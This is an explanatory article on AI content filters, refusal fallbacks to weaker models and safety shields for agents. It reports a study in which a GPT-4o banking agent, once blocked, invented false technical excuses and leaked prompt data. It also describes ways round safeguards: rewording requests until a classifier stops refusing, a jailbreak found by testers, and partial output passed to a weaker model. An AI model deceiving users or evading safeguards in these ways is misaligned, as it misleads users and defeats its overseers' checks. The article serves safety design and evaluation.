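How often a filter refuses may matter more than how it words the refusal. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 599 people each rated 18 responses from a system that refused never, occasionally or often. An explanation made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. Refusing also didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate. The system refused because information was missing or conflicting, so people may react differently to a safety block. Still, the result suggests that an operator whose guard wrongly blocks many answers should fix the guard before improving the wording of its refusals.

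Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers, even though they recognised that the made-up answers were less accurate. An operator who considered only satisfaction scores would therefore have reason to remove the filter, so operators should use these scores only to compare fallbacks that are equally safe.

### What a refusal reveals

Explaining a refusal can help attackers as well as honest users. Anthropic's refusals include a category and a sentence of explanation, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." A developer can use this information to write a suitable message, but an attacker can use it to learn which classifier flagged the request, then reword the request until the category changes or the refusal stops.

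Error messages can reveal far more. In the Guardrails AI documentation, the exception raised for personal data repeats the entire rejected text, including the name and email address. An application that shows this message to the user reveals what the check blocked, and one that writes it to an ordinary log stores the personal data there. In the "damn you!" example, the message sent back to the model includes a second forbidden word that wasn't in the draft. If the model quotes its instructions, the user sees part of the list of forbidden words.

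Redaction marks reveal what kind of information is missing. "[PHONE]" in the parcel answer shows that the bot can read staff phone numbers, and an attacker might next ask it to spell the digits as words. Even a bare refusal can confirm a secret. If an internal chatbot denies that the Leeds and York offices will close but refuses to discuss the Hull office, employees in Hull can infer that theirs will close. To avoid this, the filter has to refuse every question about office closures, including those with harmless answers.

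A reasonable compromise is to tell the user the general rule and what they can do next, return a stable code to the calling software, and keep the matched text, the score and the name of the check in a log with restricted access. For weapons and similar topics, where persistent attackers are a bigger concern than confused customers, even the general rule may reveal too much.

### What stays in the conversation after a block

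A chatbot usually sends the earlier conversation to the model with each new message, so the operator also has to decide what to keep in that history after a block. If the blocked draft stays in, the customer can write "translate your last message into French" and may get a French version that includes the driver's name. The guard then has to catch the same violation again, possibly in a language it handles less well.

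Leaving the request that caused the block in the chat history can also be a problem. IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* explains that its Granite Guardian filter reads the whole history when it checks a user's message, so one flagged message makes every later message fail the check, even a question about the weather. Anthropic's sample code avoids repeated refusals by clearing the whole history. This is simple and safe, but the user also loses earlier messages that had nothing to do with the block.

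When the request was harmless but the draft broke a rule, it is better to keep the request and replace the draft with a short neutral note. In the parcel conversation, the note could be "The assistant withheld an answer that contained personal information about staff." The customer can then ask "So when will it arrive?" and the model has enough context to reply. When the request itself was harmful, the application should remove it too. It should also remove rejected drafts and correction prompts from a re-ask, because the user never saw them and the model no longer needs them.

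The operator should still store the full record, because reviewers need the blocked drafts to find out how many blocks were wrong. The operator should also keep a count of blocks for each account, separate from the conversation. Otherwise, when blocked turns are removed from the history, each new attempt by an attacker looks like the first.

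## Passing a blocked request to a less capable model

Some requests are dangerous mainly because the strongest model would answer them so well. A filter can send such a request to a fallback model, which is usually less capable, and give the user that model's answer. A legitimate user then gets an answer instead of a refusal. If the fallback model is already publicly available, an attacker gains nothing from the switch, because they could have asked that model directly.

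The water tank's shield comes with a proof of safety, but a fallback model offers only the weaker assurance that its answer adds no danger beyond what was already available. That assurance covers only harms that depend on capability. In the parcel example, a weaker model could reveal the driver's name and phone number just as easily as a stronger one.

The main example is Anthropic's Claude Fable series. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, alongside Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of partners. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests.

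Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 turned crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits in 88.4% of trials, while Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce a known vulnerability from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. Switching to Opus 4.8 therefore removes most of the ability to write these exploits but little of the ability to reproduce known vulnerabilities.

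The gap between the two models can also close. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes a newer model that comes close to Fable 5 overall but remains behind Mythos 5 on cybersecurity. Opus 5 now answers the biology requests that Fable 5 can't. Each time Anthropic changes the fallback model, it has to measure the gap again for each kind of harm.

### From the flag to the substitute answer

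When a user asks Fable to write an exploit, its safeguards screen the exchange with the kind of cascade described earlier, a probe followed by a trained classifier. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A user can therefore trigger a block with text somebody else wrote.

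An input check blocks a request before the model produces any output, based on the request and whatever else the model has read. Only a block that comes mid-stream and acts on the output is an output filter. Both can lead to the same fallback model.

When the block comes before any output, Opus runs the same request from the beginning, and the user waits through both attempts. When it comes partway through the output of a streaming request, Anthropic keeps the partial text, inserts a marker and has the fallback model continue from there. On a non-streaming request, Anthropic drops the partial text and the fallback model starts over. If the developer has not set up a fallback, Anthropic advises discarding the partial text.

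The streaming version weakens the argument for using a less capable model. If the block comes at token 500 of an 800-token answer, Fable writes the first 500 tokens and Opus writes only the rest. Those 500 tokens may already include the part that only Fable could have written, which Opus can then build on.

The same problem can arise in long tasks. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get towards a working exploit, Anthropic's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic found that Fable made no progress on offensive tasks in its launch tests, but those tests blocked responses instead of falling back to Opus, so they don't show how much Opus could do with Fable's unfinished work.

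In the Claude apps, automatic switching is on by default. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, which may trigger another fallback if the original request is still in the conversation. If the user turns automatic switching off, a blocked request pauses the conversation, and the user chooses whether to edit the request or send it to a weaker model.

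The fallback model has safeguards of its own, described in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. As of December 2026, the routes are:

| Flagged topic | From Fable | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback (safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's) |
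| Frontier AI development | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback (Opus 5 has no such classifier) |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

Opus 4.8 can also block a request. The user then has to edit the message or, for legitimate security work, apply to a verification programme that relaxes the cybersecurity restrictions.

Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a model's reasoning because a competitor could use that reasoning to train a copy, a practice called distillation. At launch, Fable passed suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic now blocks them outright and doesn't explain why. A weaker model's reasoning may still be useful for training, so the argument that a less capable model can respond safely is less convincing here.

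### What developers receive and pay for

Anthropic's API switches a flagged request to another model only if the developer has opted in. Otherwise, it returns a normal response whose fields describe the refusal. When switching is on, further fields show which model answered.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `stop_reason` | "refusal" if no model answered |
| `stop_details.category` | `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm`, `reasoning_extraction`, `general_harms` or null |
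| `stop_details.explanation` | A sentence to show the user, whose wording may change |
| `stop_details.recommended_model` | A model to try directly if the API skipped the fallback attempt |
| `model` | The model that produced the returned message |
| `usage.iterations` | Every attempt, with its model and token counts |

A program should test `stop_reason` rather than the category, because the category can be null. The category still helps distinguish a classifier's block from the model's own refusal. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that both can have the same stop reason.

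The developer opts in by setting the `fallbacks` parameter to "default", which lets Anthropic pick a model for each category, or to a list of up to three models to try in order. If all of them decline, the developer gets the last refusal. Only a classifier's block triggers the switch, so an overloaded server still produces an ordinary error. If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets the original refusal, so an application needs enough capacity on both models.

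The setting applies to one request at a time, so a retry button or a helper agent that sends its own requests needs it too. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic sends later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model. No model declined those turns, so their text carries no marker, and a developer has to check `usage.iterations` to detect them.

Anthropic has changed several of these rules since Anthropic's June documentation:

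| | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback model for Fable | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, depending on the topic |
| Choosing it on the developer interface | The developer names it | The developer names it or uses "default" |
| Named refusal categories | Four | Five, with the addition of `general_harms` |
| Refusal before any output | Free, and outside the rate limits | Charged for `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction`, and always counted against the rate limits |
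| Refusal mid-stream | Input and streamed output charged | The same |

At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a biology request with 100,000 input tokens that is refused before any output now costs the developer $1. In June, the same refusal cost nothing. A cybersecurity refusal at that point is still free. If Opus then answers, the developer also pays for that answer at Opus's rates.

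Switching models would normally add another charge, because the new model has to store the conversation in its own cache. Anthropic refunds this charge with a "fallback credit". Under the terms Bricken and colleagues described in June, the developer paid a tenth of the normal input price for the cached part instead of 1.25 or 2 times that price.

Anthropic says it charges for some refusals to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose the categories with the fewest false positives. The charge is a modest deterrent, since someone who sends 10,000 probing requests of 1,000 tokens each would pay $100. A biologist whose legitimate request Anthropic blocks by mistake also pays.

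### How many false alarms a fallback can excuse

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable's safeguards triggered a fallback in less than 5% of sessions on average. Fable's filter was clearly far stricter than Anthropic's final probe cascade, which would have refused about 0.05% of exchanges. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable's classifiers cover much more.

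Anthropic defended this strictness partly by arguing that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal. The earlier threshold calculation supports the general idea. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, but a fallback answer is only a tenth as bad for the user as a refusal, the least harmful setting overall moves from the medium threshold to the low one. The operator should then accept 10,000 wrong blocks per million answers, instead of 1,000, to catch four more harmful answers.

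Passing a blocked request to a weaker model works only if the weaker model's answer is useful. Someone who pays for Fable to do biology research and always gets Opus isn't getting what they paid for. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

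*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed it by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own tests. Fable now answers most questions about symptoms and laboratory results, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't report a miss rate.

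A fallback model doesn't help when the classifiers miss a harmful request, because Fable answers anything they fail to flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cybersecurity safeguards before launch and found a jailbreak that worked on single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get Fable to complete several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably get it to finish a long one.

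### Measuring two models under one name

Fallbacks also make a model harder to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reported that even professional testers could not easily tell whether they were measuring Fable 5 or a weaker substitute. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find it.

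The article also states that flagged prompts never reached Fable. That can't be true of every block, since Anthropic documents refusals partway through an answer and the article describes switches partway through a task.

The testers had to decide what to do with a blocked question. Vals AI, an evaluation company, published scores under two rules:

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers blocked questions | Blocked questions count as failures |
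|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18%, second place | 55.56%, 94th place |

Both rules give valid scores. The first estimates what a customer gets with the fallback switched on, and the second estimates what a developer gets without it. Neither measures Fable's own ability in science. The overall score hardly changes, so a reader who looked only at it would miss the problem.

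Comparing pass rates by which model finished the task doesn't fully isolate the effect of switching models. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on those Opus 4.8 took over. Opus 4.8 tested by itself passed 15.8%. The drop may come partly from the switch and partly from the kind of task, because the classifiers flag mainly science and security questions, which may be harder or easier than the others.

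AISI's *Fallbacks* explains how the institute's testing software, Inspect, logs which model served each response and lets testers filter for switches between models. By default, a refusal usually scores zero, the same as a failed attempt. Inspect can instead treat each refusal as an error, so that the tester notices it. A published score should include the share of tasks that fell back and the result under each way of treating refusals. It should also have a date, since Anthropic can retune the classifiers without releasing a new model, as it did in August.

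### Weakening an answer without telling the user

For its first days, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that testers could not have found in any log. When someone asked for help with frontier AI development, such as infrastructure for training large models, Fable still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less effective. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the passage about this safeguard in the 319-page system card.

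*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes more of the original wording. Anthropic listed three possible methods: changing the user's prompt, adding "steering vectors" to the model's activations to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction, and lightly retraining a small part of the model. It estimated that the methods would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

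Goldman reported several objections to the policy. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI said Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering others, which would increase the imbalance of power without stopping frontier AI from advancing. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about researchers who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

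Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable could speed up other developers who build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their own AI chips. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help rivals build frontier models, even if part of the motive is commercial, but considers hiding the restriction a serious mistake.

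The secrecy also had a practical purpose. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, with very few false positives. Invisibility is an advantage because an attacker who gets a mediocre answer may not know that a safeguard intervened.

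But an honest user who sees the fallback can also rephrase the question, complain or use another company's model. If the answer is secretly weakened instead, they may spend a week testing a bad design. Users also can't report false alarms they don't know about, so Anthropic would have lost one of the main ways to check that there were "very few". Even at 0.03%, the policy gave AI researchers a reason to doubt any disappointing answer.

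Within about two days, Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and made these requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. It warned that users might see more false positives as a result. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

### What OpenAI and Google do

OpenAI has also rerouted requests automatically. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how monitors for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, sent high-risk traffic to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. The checks worked largely at the account level, and users could regain access to the stronger model by joining a programme for verified security work. Request logs showed which model had answered, but notices in the product appeared first in a test version of one tool and later in other tools.

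While OpenAI's service holds back a GPT-5.6 response for an additional safety check, the user can choose to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't use this check. OpenAI says this control won't switch models without telling the user. The reasoning resembles Anthropic's, since OpenAI applies the extra check only to its more capable models.

For developers, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error with the code `cyber_policy`, which can arrive in the middle of a stream, and temporary loss of access after repeated flags. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. These users keep the strong model, but it behaves more cautiously.

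Developers can also choose a substitute model for its caution rather than its lower capability. In September 2025, ChatGPT began moving emotionally sensitive conversations to a more conservative model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that many paying users were angry about losing the model they had selected.

Google appears to stop flagged requests rather than reroute them. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the Gemini API rejects an unsafe prompt with a code such as `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`. Developers can also set thresholds for filters on harassment, hate, sexual and dangerous content. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes these filters as a layer independent of the model.

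These mechanisms act at different points:

| Mechanism | What it acts on | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, block before output | The request and other text the model reads | Opus's answer or a refusal |
| Anthropic, block mid-stream | The output so far | A continuation or new answer from Opus, or a refusal |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex rerouting | Traffic from a flagged account | GPT-5.2's answer |
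| OpenAI, extra check on GPT-5.6 | The request, the response or recent account activity, with the response held back | The answer after a delay, or a notice that it can't be shown |
| Google, prompt rejection | The request | A reason code |
| Google, content filters | The output | A blocked response |

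## Correcting an agent's actions when stopping is unsafe

When a filter blocks a chatbot's answer, the user goes without it, but blocking an action can be worse. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle and a filter rejects its next command without sending another, the car hits the obstacle. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) address this problem with a filter that takes over the steering.

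Actions can also be irreversible. A filter can discard a bad draft, but it can't reverse a payment that has already been sent. It is also hard to judge an action's danger from its wording. "Steer straight" is harmless or fatal depending on what lies ahead, so the judge has to predict consequences.

The robots in Thumm and colleagues' work always kept a verified plan for stopping. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) states the general point that a safe stop is a kind of recovery and takes more than suppressing the current action.

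### A monitor, a fallback policy and a switching rule

Pandya and colleagues borrow the idea of a safety filter from control engineering. It has a monitor $\Delta$, which scores each action the agent proposes, a fallback policy $\pi_{\text{safe}}$, which supplies a replacement, and a rule for switching between them:

$$
\text{action sent} =
\begin{cases}
a & \text{if } \Delta(z,a) > 0,\\
\pi_{\text{safe}}(z) & \text{otherwise.}
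\end{cases}
$$

Here $a$ is the agent's proposal and $z$ is the guard's internal summary of its recent observations. The filter sits where a post-posed shield would, but its monitor and fallback are both learned, and its observations are text, such as a description of a road or the structure of a web page.

The designer specifies what counts as failure with a margin $\ell(s)$, the signed distance between the state $s$ and failure. For a car, this is the number of metres to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the number of dollars left in the budget. A negative margin means failure. The safety value of a situation is then

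$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t).$$

The minimum selects the worst moment in the future, and the maximum selects the policy that makes this moment as good as possible. If a car's best route passes an obstacle with 3 metres to spare and is otherwise clear, the value is 3. Nothing can outweigh a crash in this value, whereas enough progress could in an ordinary return, which adds up rewards.

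The situations with $V(z) \ge 0$ are a weaker, learned counterpart of the shield's winning region. The winning region guarantees safety whatever the environment does, but "worst" here refers to the worst moment along a route, and the training equation averages over chance events.

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) describes two earlier robotics methods that pair a task policy with a recovery policy. Recovery RL switches to the recovery policy when the estimated probability of a future violation passes a threshold. SAILR compares the agent's action with the backup policy's and switches only if the agent's action looks sufficiently worse. This comparison seems useful when every option is risky, because switching then helps only if the backup would do better.

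### A warning that comes too late

In the driving simulation, the car travels at a constant 10 metres a second and cannot brake. Every half second, or 5 metres, the agent steers left, right or straight ahead. The tightest turn has a radius of 12 metres, and the obstacles are discs with a radius of 10 metres.

Suppose the car is heading for the centre of an obstacle $d$ metres away, with nothing else nearby. If it turns as hard as it can, it follows a circle whose centre is 12 metres to its side. The clearance as it passes the obstacle is the distance between the two centres minus both radii:

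$$\sqrt{d^2 + 12^2} - 12 - 10.$$

A negative result means a crash. A monitor that looks one step ahead asks only whether the next 5 metres contain a collision.

| Distance to the obstacle's edge | One-step verdict on "straight" | Clearance if the car turns now | Clearance if it goes straight once, then turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | Pass | +3.1 m | −1.2 m |
| 7 m | Pass | −1.2 m | −5.0 m |
| 2 m | Block | −5.0 m | Crash before it can turn |

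The one-step monitor blocks "straight" at 2 metres from the edge, when no steering can save the car. A monitor based on the safety value blocks it at 12 metres, because even the best outcome after going straight is a crash, and the fallback then turns with 3.1 metres to spare. The car has to start turning at least 8.4 metres from the edge, but the one-step monitor can't block anything until the car is within 5 metres, so giving it a better driver as its fallback wouldn't help.

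### Training both parts on outcomes

The guard learns a score $Q(z,a)$ for each action, which should satisfy

$$Q(z,a) = \min\Big\{\ell(s'),\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(z',a')\big]\Big\},$$

where $s'$ and $z'$ are the state and summary after the action. The score is the smaller of the margin just after the action and the best that can still follow. At 12 metres, "straight" leaves the car 7 metres from the obstacle but with a best future of −1.2, so its score is −1.2.

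Because repeated updates with this equation might never settle, Pandya and colleagues train towards a discounted version,

$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\Big\},$$

with $\gamma = 0.99$. The driving guard is a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which learned by trial and error in the simulator for 66 hours on one graphics card.

The filter's monitor checks whether the proposed action's score is positive, and its fallback takes the action with the highest score. Because both use the same scores, training makes the timing of an intervention depend on what the fallback can do. If the fallback improves at sharp turns, the scores near obstacles rise and the agent can drive closer to them before the fallback takes over. A less capable fallback should lead the monitor to intervene earlier.

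For driving, the researchers added a second margin for reaching the end of the track. Without it, a car that circled forever on an empty stretch of road would count as perfectly safe.

### Results in driving and shopping

Pandya and colleagues call their guard ReGuard. They tested it on driving because they could compute a close approximation of the ideal filter for that task and compare ReGuard with it. They don't propose that language models should drive cars. In the first test, each system steered for the whole drive.

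| What steered the car | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with full knowledge of the state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Policy trained to copy that filter's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Although ReGuard had only a text description, it came within eight points of the filter that had the exact state. Two policies learned from safety verdicts on single actions, and their results depended heavily on the source of those verdicts. The policy trained on the filter's verdicts did better than ReGuard, but the one trained on a language model's verdicts failed more than half the time. The general models are old by now, and GPT-5 had little chance to reason, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models could do.

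In the shopping test, the agent had to get a cart under a $50 budget before checkout and could remove at most five items. Doing nothing would leave the order over budget. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts (87.5%), and the untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded from five. With so few carts, the 95% confidence interval for ReGuard runs from 47% to nearly 100%. In one failure, a larger Llama model used up its removals on the wrong items and still had expensive ones in the cart at checkout.

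### Why the stop-only guard looked safest

The researchers next used the guards as filters. Three open Llama models drove, and the guards intervened only when a monitor was triggered. For comparison, the researchers trained a monitor in the style of Llama Guard whose only response was to stop. Its 200,000 training examples were each labelled by whether the next step led to failure.

This guard had the lowest failure rate, but the cars reached the goal no more often than without it. Suppose that 30 of 100 unguarded cars reach the goal and 70 crash. If the guard ends 60 of the crashing runs before the crash, the failure rate falls from 70% to 10%, but still only 30 cars arrive. Ending a run is harmless in the simulator because the car disappears, but a real car would keep moving.

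Pandya and colleagues then gave the same monitor recovery policies, including the one that had reached the goal 81.9% of the time when it steered throughout. The success rate hardly improved. That policy could drive well, but it got control too late, as in the worked example. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models and needed no retraining to switch between them.

In a further test, the guard could only give advice, and another language model played the driver. ReGuard's advice raised the share of safe arrivals from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a second driver that obeyed only urgent-sounding advice, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The researchers gave the guard the correct manoeuvre and told it how the second driver behaved, so the test measured how persuasive its advice was rather than whether it could choose the right manoeuvre. The guard gave advice at 62% of steps with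 the first driver and 72% with the second, so often that a human driver might well stop listening.

### Where a learned recovery can fail

ReGuard overestimated its fallback's ability to recover. It passed 99% of the actions after which the fallback kept the car safe, but blocked only 56% of those after which the fallback failed. For a text filter, these would be a false-positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 44%. An operator could make the guard intervene earlier and more often by requiring a score above, say, half a metre instead of zero, but this wouldn't fix scores that are badly wrong.

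The guard also depends on a simulator that predicts outcomes reliably. Such a simulator is easy to write for a car driving among discs, but much harder for an agent that negotiates contracts or administers a company's servers. Learning on the live system is a poor substitute. *SEVI* (2026) points out that a robot needs recovery actions when it is close to failing, and experimenting at that point can break it. The paper's recovery policy therefore learns from recorded demonstrations and stays close to them.

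*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) proposes building a filter without a simulator, from the logs that agents already keep of states, actions and outcomes. The filter is meant to cap the probability of an unsafe outcome within a task of limited length, whichever agent it is used with. However, ordinary logs may contain few near-disasters, which are the most important cases for building such a filter.

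Changing the rule is also a problem, because ReGuard learns one fixed definition of failure. Shared inputs are a subtler problem. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a filter using the same corrupted camera feed or map as the planner can repeat the planner's mistake. ReGuard gets the same kind of text description as the agent, so if that description omits an obstacle, both may choose actions that hit it.

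### Checking tool calls against written rules

Much office work has written rules but no simulator. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to extract rules from policy documents and write them in temporal logic, the notation used for the water tank. When a web agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent looks up the relevant rules, collects evidence on whether their conditions hold, and runs code to check each rule.

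A broken rule doesn't always lead to a block. Some extracted rules are wrong or unimportant, so each has a learned weight, and the filter allows an action only if

$$P(\text{act}) - P(\text{don't act}) \ge \epsilon,$$

where the probabilities depend on the total weight of the rules that each choice satisfies. Suppose acting breaks one rule that not acting would satisfy, and $\epsilon = -0.2$. If the rule's weight is 2, the difference is −0.76 and the filter blocks the action. If the weight is 0.2, the difference is −0.10 and the action goes ahead. This reduces false alarms, but it also means that ShieldAgent doesn't enforce its rules in the way the tank's shield does. Models also supply much of the evidence, and the code can't correct a wrong reading of a web page.

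On recorded tasks, ShieldAgent's verdicts were correct 90.4% of the time under one kind of attack and 91.7% under another, with an average false-positive rate of 4.8%. It found 90.1% of the rules that agents had broken. Each verdict took 31 to 34 seconds, which is acceptable for a purchase but too slow for steering.

Chen and colleagues also ran it alongside a live agent, where it gave feedback at every step. The table shows how many of the successfully completed tasks complied with policy.

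| Website type | Agent alone | With ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 46.8% | 65.3% |
| Content management | 53.2% | 68.4% |
| Reddit | 45.9% | 60.2% |
| GitLab | 22.8% | 50.7% |
| Maps | 67.9% | 80.5% |
| Customer records | 36.0% | 55.9% |

The gains are large, but the agent still broke a rule in between a fifth and a half of the tasks it completed. Accuracy on recordings is evidently a poor predictor of compliance in live use.

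*MENTOR* stays closer to the original shield. It turns a company manual into a game between the agent and its environment, and allows a tool call only if it leaves some way to finish the task that complies with the manual. In its main example, an agent must book a trip from Toronto to Chicago. The manual requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only for an urgent reason and when no economy seat is available. The shield blocks an early booking and tells the agent to check the distance, which turns out to be 700 km. It then blocks a business-class ticket because nobody has given an urgent reason, and allows an economy booking.

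The shield also blocks the agent from declaring the task finished until the booking has succeeded, so giving up counts as a violation. A monitor that can only halt an agent can't enforce this requirement. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes another rule-based monitor for tool calls, cites Schneider's result that halting can enforce only safety properties, such as the water tank's rules.

In tests across eight domains, small open models shielded by *MENTOR* had higher compliance than unshielded proprietary ones. Its proof covers the formal rules, but a language model translates the manual into those rules and the task and some tool results into the events they refer to, and either translation can be wrong. The same caution applies to *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026), where a synthesized shield guards a language model's commands to a walking robot in real time.

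When a shield correctly blocks an agent's action, the agent may still explain the refusal dishonestly. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) studied this with a banking agent built on GPT-4o. An automaton barred the agent from opening billing records while a simulated customer kept demanding them. When the agent could still refer the customer elsewhere or drop its persona, it invented no technical faults in 360 turns, though it leaked data from its prompt 62 times. After the researchers removed these options, it made up excuses in six of eight long sessions, such as a delayed "hand-off" between systems. The test used one older model under deliberately harsh instructions, but the remedy is simple: a shield that blocks a call should give the agent a true explanation that it may pass on.

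### Holding, rehearsing and undoing a tool call

Most operators don't have a simulator or a formal model of their business, but they can still choose a better response than a bare refusal. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists several such responses. The examples here are invented.

| Fallback | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold for approval | A $4,000 payment waits for a manager | The delay may do harm |
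| Dry run | A delete command first reports that it would remove 12,400 records | The data may change before the real run |
| Staged execution | The agent deletes ten records, checks the result and continues | The first ten are gone |
| Rollback | The operator restores yesterday's database | Today's valid changes disappear too |
| Compensating action | The company refunds a mistaken charge | The customer may already have paid an overdraft fee |

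Holding an action is the obvious choice when nobody can undo it, but the delay can also do harm. If an agent has to cancel a hotel room by 6 p.m. and nobody reads the request for approval until 7, the room still has to be paid for. Every hold therefore needs a deadline and a default action to take when it passes, and the operator should choose these separately for each type of action.

Approval also takes people's time. If 100 agents each make 200 tool calls a day and the filter holds 5% of them, staff have 1,000 requests to review daily, or about 17 hours of work at a minute each. They will probably start approving requests without reading them. Holding only the irreversible calls, perhaps one in 200, reduces this to 100 requests. Which calls to hold depends on the organisation. *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025) gives the example of adjusting medication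 doses, which a hospital may forbid an agent to do without human review but a research lab may permit.

A dry run is useful when the danger is that an action will affect too many records. If an agent means to delete 12 test accounts but the dry run lists 12,400, the agent can see that its search was too broad and correct it before any harm is done. Once the list is correct, the program should delete exactly those records instead of running the search again, since new records may match by then.

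Undo works only if someone prepared for it, by taking a snapshot before the call or by using a tool that keeps deleted items for a time. It can't help once someone has read an email or a password has leaked. Operators should test it on realistic cases, because a backup that nobody has restored may not work.

A system can try several fallbacks in order. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a robot that first brakes, then backs up to its last position with a safe option, then searches for a new plan, and finally calls a human operator. Braking comes first because the designers verify in advance that it is safe throughout the robot's operating range. A software agent may have no equivalent action. If it halts a transfer between accounts after the withdrawal but before the deposit, the money is missing from both. The safe response is to complete or reverse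 the transfer before stopping.

The robot paper also calls for reporting how often each fallback is used alongside the collision rate, since a robot that avoids collisions by constantly stopping is of little use. For a software agent, the operator should likewise count holds, rollbacks and abandoned tasks, and report them next to the share of tasks the agent finished without breaking a rule.

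## Working out what a filter can guarantee

A post-posed shield is proven to keep the agent from ever breaking its rule and to interfere only when it must. An output filter is in the same place in the loop, but it has these guarantees only if its parts meet the conditions the proof depends on.

| Property | Post-posed shield | Output filter |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A formal rule that settles every sequence of events | Usually a written policy that a trained model interprets |
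| Model of the environment | A conservative abstraction of everything the environment can do | Usually none, since nobody can model what readers do with a text |
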